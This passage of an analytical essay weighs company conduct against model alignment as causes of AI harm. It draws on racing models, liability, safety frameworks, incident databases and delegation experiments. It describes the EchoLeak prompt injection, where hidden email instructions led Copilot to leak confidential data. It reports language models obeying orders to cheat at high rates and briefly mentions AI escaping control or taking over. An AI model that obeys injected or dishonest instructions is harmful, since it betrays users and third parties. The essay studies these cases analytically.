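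The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A firm chooses how fast to develop and release AI, from *x* = 0 (not at all) to *x* = 1 (as fast as it can). Speed earns it *B* × *x*. The chance of a disaster is *k* × *x*², so doubling the speed quadruples the risk, and better alignment lowers *k*. A disaster costs the firm *L*, which includes only the loss that the firm itself bears. The firm picks the speed that maximises:

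*Bx* − *L* × *kx*²

At the best speed, the gain from going slightly faster (*B*) equals the extra expected loss (2*Lkx*). As long as the answer is below the cap of 1, this gives:

*x* = *B* / (2*Lk*)

risk = *kx*² = *B*² / (4*L*²*k*)

The table starts from *B* = 1, *L* = 10 and *k* = 0.1.

| Case | *k* | *L* | Speed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| *k* halved by better alignment | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 5% |
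| Firm bears twice the loss | 0.1 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.6% |
| *k* cut to a quarter | 0.025 | 10 | 1 | 2.5% |
| *k* cut to a tenth | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 1% |

Halving *k* doubles the risk because the firm responds by doubling its speed. The firm's expected payoff also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5. Once the firm reaches full speed, each further gain in alignment lowers the risk, but the risk doesn't return to its original level until *k* has fallen to a quarter of its original value.

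Liability has the opposite pattern. It works well when the firm is going below full speed, but may do nothing when the firm is at full speed. With *k* = 0.01, the firm would go at full speed for any *L* up to 50, so doubling *L* from 10 to 20 would not change the risk.

The sharp rise in risk from better alignment depends on each increase in speed being worth as much as the last. If the gains taper off, so that speed earns *B* × (*x* − *x*²/2), halving *k* from 0.1 raises the risk only from 1.1% to 1.25%, and halving it again brings the risk back to 1.1%. The strong effect of *L* depends on the firm foreseeing its losses and weighing them correctly. The benefit of alignment at full speed depends on the cap staying where it is.

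Robert Trager and four co-authors study the same effect among competing companies. In their model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains, each level of safety limits how well a company's AI can perform. A safety breakthrough makes AI of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies build more capable and riskier systems to beat their rivals. Economists call this risk compensation. With seatbelts, for example, more careless driving usually offsets only part of the safety benefit, but competition between companies can offset all of it.

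Companies already at a "performance boundary", where further improvement is prohibitively expensive, cannot respond this way. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are careless, because they are then more likely to be at the boundary. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice, since this requires quite restrictive assumptions, so the jump from 2.5% to 5% is an extreme case. The boundary could also move if safety research leads to more capable technology.

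Whether safety work leads companies to move faster, offsetting some of its benefit, depends largely on whether they are holding back now. A reader commenting on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that they are not, and that safety work therefore has no such offset. There is some more recent evidence of restraint. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its most advanced training on pause while it worked on alignment benchmarks, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* expected customers to wait longer for new models as a result. This shows that a leading developer sometimes goes slower than it could, but not how much faster it would go if alignment improved.

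### Racing to be first

A firm with rivals also has to consider what happens if one of them builds powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to do so. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

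Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, which is worth *se*/*µ* per unit of safety given up. It also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs 1/*n*. The two balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is:

risk = 1 − *µ* / (*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams face no risk, but five teams have a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers that chance to 20%.

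In the model, risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same values in the formulas, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, technical work matters through its effect on *µ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. They suggest favouring approaches to AI in which a team gains little from carelessness. The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its safety level once and the winner takes everything, so no team can slow down in exchange for a rival doing the same.

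*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the stable pattern is "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be stable, so firms in identical circumstances might race or cooperate depending on what they expect of each other.

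For example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5% a year. Both would be better off pacing forever than racing forever if racing carried a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5% a year. Each might still be tempted to get ahead, so preferring that both pace does not guarantee that they will.

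Here, faster safety research encourages restraint, because a firm that waits for it gives up less. But even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. To avoid one, the firms also need to agree roughly on how dangerous racing is. Two firms that wrongly believe the danger is low will race just as they would if they were right.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much coordination might achieve. In the model, three labs are in a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab wants to win a commercial prize by arriving early and ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. If the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise the labs' own joint payoff,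 lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. It calls for audits and other safety controls but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

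The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The 75% starting risk is an assumption from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. Gan also treats safety effort as fixed, though real companies can change it.

Gan finds that faster development offsets only part of a safety gain. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed drops from 75% to 63%. The labs then speed up, which raises it to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested, the speedup offset 26–34% of the gain. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would do it.

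These three papers reach different conclusions about openness because they model different kinds of information and different opportunities to react. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capabilities encourages recklessness when teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In Gan's model, labs that published all their findings immediately would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications would also reach foreign competitors.

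#### How people behave in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to such incentives. The main analysis included 338 participants, who played in pairs. They repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

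Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was less robust.

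The experiment showed no difference between 60% and 90%, which is a reason for caution about the worked model, in which a firm always responds to a larger expected loss. But the experiment is only weak evidence about how AI developers would respond to liability, because a player in a short game is a poor stand-in for a company with lawyers, insurers and a board.

### Regulating one link in the chain

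A rule can also change how companies share the work of making a product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The developer sets the product's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each firm pays for its own improvement, and in the paper's simplest example the cost is the square of that improvement. The two firms share the revenue, which equals the final level of safety.

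The table applies their formulas to an equal split of the revenue.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the product becomes slightly less safe, even though it already exceeded that standard. The developer stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist has to meet the standard. The specialist then does all the safety work, stops at the legal minimum, and makes almost no profit.

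Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak rule will backfire in this way. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Rules on both firms can leave everyone better off, as in the last row of the table. Each firm wants the other to promise more effort, but neither can rely on such a promise unless the law enforces it. This may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

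The result depends on one firm's safety work being able to replace the other's, which it often can't. If a bank's assistant invents fee rules because of how the developer trained the AI model, the bank can add checks but may be unable to remove the fault. The economic model also assumes that customers pay for safety and that regulators can measure it and enforce their rules. The fall in safety in this example is also small. More broadly, a rule aimed at deployers can affect how much effort developers put into alignment.

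### Why firms may bear too little of the loss

In the worked model, doubling *L* cuts the risk to a quarter. But *L* is the firm's own loss, which can be much smaller than the harm.

Some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as phishing victims, and may cost the firm nothing. Even Gan's common rule includes only the labs' own losses. Adding outsiders' losses would favour going slower still, though Gan also leaves out benefits to customers, which could favour going faster.

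A firm also can't lose more than it has, and economists call it judgment-proof when it could cause more damage than it could pay for. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs the firm nothing extra, so the threat of a lawsuit no longer gives it a reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion in early 2026. If a disaster killed a million people and a court awarded $10 million for each, the bill would be $10 trillion, almost fourteen times OpenAI's value. That value would probably also collapse as the claims arrived. A start-up about to fail has even less to lose, which gives it a reason to gamble when it falls behind.

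Victims may also be unable to show who harmed them. They may not know that an AI system was involved, or several systems may have contributed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Precautions at any one mine would not have saved him, so no single mine is a but-for cause of his death, even though the mines together killed him. Some courts would hold every mine liable anyway, but under a strict but-for test all five could escape liability.

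These problems can combine. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of harm, the firm's assets are worth 20, and victims have an even chance of tracing the harm to it. The firm's expected loss is then 10, the starting value of *L* in the worked model, and it accepts a risk of 2.5%. If it bore all 100, it would accept a risk of 0.025%. Doubling the damages would make no difference, because the firm couldn't pay them. Making the harm fully traceable would double *L* to 20 and lower the risk to 0.6%.

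### Must frontier companies maximise profit?

Some critics think that frontier AI companies have no choice but to maximise profit. As Gallagher recounts the argument, training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and the investors and suppliers of computing power who pay for it will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company that makes such commitments anyway will lose their support and then its place at the frontier, leaving only companies that act like profit maximisers, whatever their founders wanted.

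Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, said the old version put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he does not believe this led it to make unreasonable judgements. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in some circumstances, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

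But firms that care only about profit do not always race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they slow down if the danger to their future profits is large enough. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can also help a company attract customers and skilled staff, prepare for future regulation, and limit the damage after an accident. Commercial pressure can therefore encourage caution as well as racing, but it does not protect outsiders from harms that don't affect the company's profits.

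Companies also don't weigh tradeoffs as neatly as economic models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that how much a safety measure reduces usefulness may not be the main factor in whether it is politically feasible. A company might reject a measure that barely reduces usefulness because an influential team dislikes it, or adopt one that reduces usefulness a lot because its leaders care about it.

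OpenAI's pause is harder to interpret. Delaying products looks like a sacrifice, but another breach like the one at Hugging Face could have cost the company more. If any costly precaution can count as long-term profit-seeking, no evidence could disprove the claim that companies maximise profit, and the claim doesn't help predict what they will do. A more useful version would be that companies keep expensive safeguards only while their rivals do the same.

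#### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Williams and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the references were vague. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, said only that they would consider what a model added to existing tools.

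Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses were more direct. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

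These clauses have changed over time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed for something similar only in an extreme emergency, and the company broadened the wording in 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

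The companies' reasoning makes sense in some cases. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may achieve little. But this assumes that the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. The reasoning fails more clearly for accidents. If a model gives dangerous health advice, a second model with the same fault will give that advice to more people. Two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control carry almost twice the risk of one.

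A company may also misjudge its rival's safeguards, because it usually can't inspect them and has a commercial reason to underestimate them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal group made recommendations on safeguards, OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject them, and a board committee oversaw the leaders' decisions. If several companies each accept a small increase in risk, the total increase can be large even if no single decision looks reckless.

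The clauses support the claim that competition affects safeguards, but they are weak evidence of companies' motives. A company that cared only about profit would want permission to match a careless rival, and so might one that cared only about total risk, because it could then move staff from safeguards that had become pointless to work that still helped. OpenAI's promise to remain safer than the rival goes further than a company interested only in profit would need to, although such a promise is easy to make before the company has to keep it.

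Conditional rules could even encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race can lead firms to go slowly now. A company that would suffer if its rivals lowered their safeguards has a reason to keep its own. This works only if companies can see what the others are doing and the response hurts the company that lowered its safeguards first. A clause that lets a company quietly relax its safeguards based on its own guess about a competitor is a much weaker deterrent.

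## What counts of recorded incidents show

Incident databases record harm that AI systems have already contributed to, whereas economic models describe what companies would do under assumed conditions. Researchers have sorted these incidents by cause, intent and organisation. Their counts are the most direct evidence on the first meaning of "matters more", the share of past harm that came from people and companies rather than from AI models.

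### How the databases work

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018. He recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that aviation had become safe partly by studying its failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a news report to the database, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the database's definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so unproven allegations count. Editors have a longer procedure for cases where the date or the responsible party is in dispute.

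One incident often has several reports. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database's editors added 148 incidents between May and July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). New records often describe older events, however.

Two other collections are larger. The AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies about AI, had 2,249 records at the time *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) used it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news reports about AI. It includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents after removing hazards and duplicates, and 68% of them came from the OECD monitor alone.

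Recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only the most serious cases. Even if the totals are safe minimums, the share of each kind of incident may be too high or too low, since unreported incidents may differ in kind from reported ones.

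### Human or AI, intentional or not

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses a language model to read the reports on each case in the AI Incident Database and classify it by the entity responsible (human, AI or other), whether that entity acted intentionally, and whether the harm arose before or after deployment. About half of the incidents are labelled intentional, and only 2% are labelled pre-deployment. According to the repository, the shares labelled intentional and human-caused both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

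This is a large change from the database's early years. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents recorded by then. Much of the difference comes from tools that generate video, voices and images, which are now involved in around half of reported incidents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Most of the malicious cases, 329 of 426, were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

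These figures show that misuse is common, but they are weak evidence of how developers and deployers behaved. The human in these incidents is often a scammer who neither built nor deployed the system. If a fraudster persuades a bank's AI assistant to reverse a payment, someone classifying the incident would reasonably enter "human" and "intentional", even though a better-aligned model might have refused and a human reviewer might have caught the transfer.

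The timing label is also easy to misread. A flaw introduced during training usually hurts nobody until people use the model, so developers' decisions before release could have caused more than 2% of the harm.

The results also depend heavily on which incidents researchers include. The table compares three samples sorted with the same MIT risk categories.

| Sample | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety and failures |
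|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, earlier version of the MIT tracker | 35% | 22% |
| Three databases combined, 9,001 incidents | 43% | 13% |
| 1,901 of those incidents, linked to companies that file with the US securities regulator | 8% | 30% |

The last two rows come from Allmendinger and colleagues. The smaller sample contains almost no misuse because misuse records often name no company. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases, nobody had identified who provided or deployed the system. A study will therefore find mostly system failures if it covers only well-known companies, and mostly misuse if it includes anonymous deepfakes.

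*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) included only incidents involving production systems between 2019 and 2025, which left 133. It found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures.

### Organisational causes

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) comes closer to addressing whether organisations or models are at fault. Two researchers read 202 reports of privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository. They coded the reports separately and then settled their disagreements. An incident could have several causes, so the shares of incidents with each cause add up to 113%.

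| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational policies and decisions | 117 | 58% |
| Actions or attitudes of people | 69 | 34% |
| Technical faults in the AI | 25 | 12% |
| Harmful functions that developers built in | 10 | 5% |
| Government actions or gaps in the law | 8 | 4% |

The most common organisational cause was a company's failure to tell people how it would use their data, or to get their consent. Another cause was breaking the law. For example, regulators fined several companies for using AI to monitor employees. Other causes included weak data security and social media platforms' lack of rules on AI-generated content.

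The 5% figure understates the role of developers because it covers only harmful functions, such as software that removes the clothes from people in photographs. If a developer trained a model on its customers' data without asking them, the researchers classed the cause as organisational. When they coded incidents by who was responsible rather than by cause, developers and their partners formed the largest group. The category for people includes misuse, but also public distrust of AI, such as the opposition of more than 56,000 parents to AI textbooks in South Korea.

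Selecting privacy and ethics cases favours organisational causes, because complaints about consent are usually against companies. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* made nearly the opposite choice. It searched 3,754 records from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database for failures between people and AI agents, and kept 695. It excluded harms that came solely from corporate data practices, which are central to the other study. Each choice suits its own question, but neither result can be used to estimate how much AI harm overall is due to organisations.

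### Who responds after an incident

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the database and found that only 48 incidents had such a tag. Of the 163 tagged reports, five met the database's own definition of an official response. Most of the rest were remarks to journalists or reactions from victims, schools and politicians.

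Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. These shares imply that about 4% of incidents involving one known developer-deployer had a tagged response, compared with about 15% of incidents where both the developer and the deployer were unknown.

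That comparison needs care because when the company is unknown, the "responses" must come from someone else. Most of the anonymous cases were deepfakes, and the tags recorded public anger and calls for new laws. With only 48 incidents, tagging a few differently could also change the percentages noticeably. The safer conclusion is that naming a company does not by itself make it explain what happened. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies engaged more seriously when a regulator had authority over the harm. This fits the definition of accountability as answering to a forum that can impose consequences.

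Companies listed in the United States must tell investors, in regulatory filings, about risks that could affect the value of their shares. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with the 1,901 incidents in their smaller sample. In half of the cases, the company's filings did not mention that kind of risk before or after the incident. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

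The pattern matches what the economic models would predict if firms attend mainly to losses they bear themselves, but it doesn't prove that they do, because Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what each incident cost the company. Their sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, the owner of Google.

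McGregor suggests that one reason for the silence is that a company with a detailed record of the harm its AI has done may have to give that record to people suing it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Liability may therefore make companies both more careful and less willing to document their failures. If so, the databases would lack the cases that reveal the most about company conduct.

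### Misuse outside the databases

Security agencies hear about some attacks that never become public incidents. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

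The attackers used software written for authorised security tests and ran it with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness. They worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently than people without such tools, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Martin's report doesn't give the number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

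According to the claim about prevention, the attacks would have failed if the organisations under attack had acted differently. AI may also have mattered, because without it the attackers might never have found a forgotten password or had time to try it. As with the bank's three faults, changing either the organisations' conduct or the attackers' access to AI could have prevented the same attack.

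Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot close an attacker's account or prevent retraining, so the decision to publish may matter more than how well the original model behaved.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse of their services, which can include details that journalists rarely have, such as what an attacker asked for, which requests the model refused and how the requests fitted together. But a developer cannot see what people do with another company's model or with an open model on their own computers, and a reseller can hide many customers behind one account. If the number of banned accounts rises, misuse may have increased or the developer may have become better at finding it. Developers also choose which cases to publish, so their reports are good evidence that a type of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

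### From counts to importance

The databases depend mainly on news coverage, which favours surprising and controversial events. News outlets may cover a scammer who impersonates a film star but never report a chatbot that gives thousands of customers slightly wrong advice about fees, even though the chatbot could do more harm in total. Richards and colleagues add that the reports in the AI Incident Database are almost all in English and that a few people have submitted hundreds each. They suspect that the many cases about police technology partly reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

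Classifying incidents adds further uncertainty. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository had two experts classify ten incidents and compared their labels with those of eight language models. All the models did well on the causal labels. The experts agreed only weakly on how severe the harms were, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Four of the models agreed with the experts on the EU AI Act's risk levels less often than chance would predict. The best model matched human performance after the team rewrote its instructions, but the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. With so few cases, changing the label of one incident moves some scores by ten percentage points.

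A single label leaves out an incident's other causes, as it would for the fifty banks in the earlier example, so coders can agree on a label that isn't informative. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gives each of 1,331 incidents involving children one main failure, defined as the one that "most proximally contributed". This makes the totals easy to add up, but the nearest cause is often the user's action or the model's answer, and would seldom be a decision to cut safety testing a year earlier.

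A more serious problem is that databases leave out harm that somebody prevented. Suppose people ask a model for help with 100,000 scams, it refuses 99% of the requests, and each request it fulfils leads to a fraud. Even a complete database would contain only those 1,000 frauds, all labelled "human" and "intentional", so alignment would appear to have nothing to do with them. If the model had refused nothing and everyone had gone through with their scam, there would have been 100,000 frauds. The better a protection works, the less the count shows its importance, and this also applies to a bank's reviewers or a developer's monitoring.

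Growth in use can also hide progress. If the number of requests doubles to 200,000 and the refusal rate improves to 99.25%, the number of frauds rises by half, to 1,500, even though the model has become safer. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how often people use each system and for what, which the databases don't record.

Incident counts are least useful for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be about 90%. Even at 10% a year, it would be about 35%. That the databases contain no AI takeover is therefore weak evidence that one won't happen, particularly if the risk comes from systems more capable than those of the past decade. A takeover would also add only one incident to the count, though it could do more harm than all the recorded incidents combined.

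### Records that could show the cause

Incidents involving AI agents are especially hard to explain from news reports, because an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone notices a problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving agents. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI took some action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the others were demonstrations by researchers or responsibly disclosed flaws, so the 24% reflects what the registry collected and is not an estimate of how likely an agent is to cause harm.

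Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate such cases without choosing a single cause. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and look for a chain of three kinds of factor:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, and the code that connects it to users and tools.
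- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent does. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

If the bank's assistant wrongly refunds a payment, the cognitive error might be that it ignored a limit in its instructions. The context might include a misleading message from the customer and a payment tool that required no approval. A system factor might be training that rewarded the model for pleasing customers. An investigator could record all of these, but the categories do not match the division between alignment and conduct, because system factors include both the model's training and safeguards such as filters.

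To test these explanations, investigators need logs of the agent's instructions, inputs, reasoning and actions. They also need documentation of the system, including recent changes, and records of which tools the agent could use and what happened when it used them. Public databases have almost none of this, and companies may not keep it for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. Even complete logs have limits, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

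Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information shows that the system's filters failed to stop the attack, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. With access to the same version of the system, an investigator could rerun the attack with a different filter, and then with a different model, to see which change would have stopped it.

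## Experiments that vary the people or vary the model

Since 2025, researchers have published several experiments that vary people's conduct or the model, as one could by rerunning the EchoLeak attack with a different filter and then with a different model. Few set out to compare conduct with alignment. Some changed what people could gain, how they gave instructions or how they divided the work. Others gave one task to many models, or gave one model many versions of a task. These experiments provide the best evidence on but-for effects, but most used games or simulations, so the size of an effect is less reliable than its direction.

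### People who hand the work to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants watched ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned each reported roll's value in cents, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned how each person using the program instructed it.

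| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The program followed its settings, so its alignment can't explain the differences. Köbis and colleagues think the interfaces differ in how plainly a person has to state the lie. To cheat with rules, a participant must tell the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, while a participant using the dial can ask for profit and leave the details to the program. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

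The dial may make the drop in honesty look larger than it was, because only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead. Nobody could earn more than 60 cents, so it is unclear how people would behave with a salary at stake. Still, product designers have to choose between something like rules and something like a dial, and in this game that choice changed honesty by about 60 percentage points.

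Köbis and colleagues then turned to language models and had 390 people write ordinary instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and there was no clear difference between what they asked of people and of machines. In a similar experiment on tax, participants declared income and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They asked machines for slightly more cheating, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for people.

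The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. An organisation that replaces its clerks with such a model therefore loses some people who would have refused a dishonest order, even if its managers are no worse than before. This resembles, on a small laboratory scale, the worry that AI could make coups easier because a ruler would no longer need soldiers who might disobey.

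The models did what the person instructing them wanted, and the Red Cross received less as a result. Whether the models' obedience counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter.

Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings against cheating. They used three wordings, from a general reminder about fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting, and put each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the orders to cheat fully in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98%. GPT-4 usually refused after any of the six warnings. The other three still usually cheated unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's message. The same warning from a deployer could therefore work well with one model and fail with another. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may respond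 differently.

In a supplementary study, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. A developer whose model refuses to cheat could therefore lose some customers to a competitor whose model complies.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, people behaved better when they delegated. Whether delegating makes people behave better or worse seems to depend on what they delegate and how.

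### Training a model to win customers

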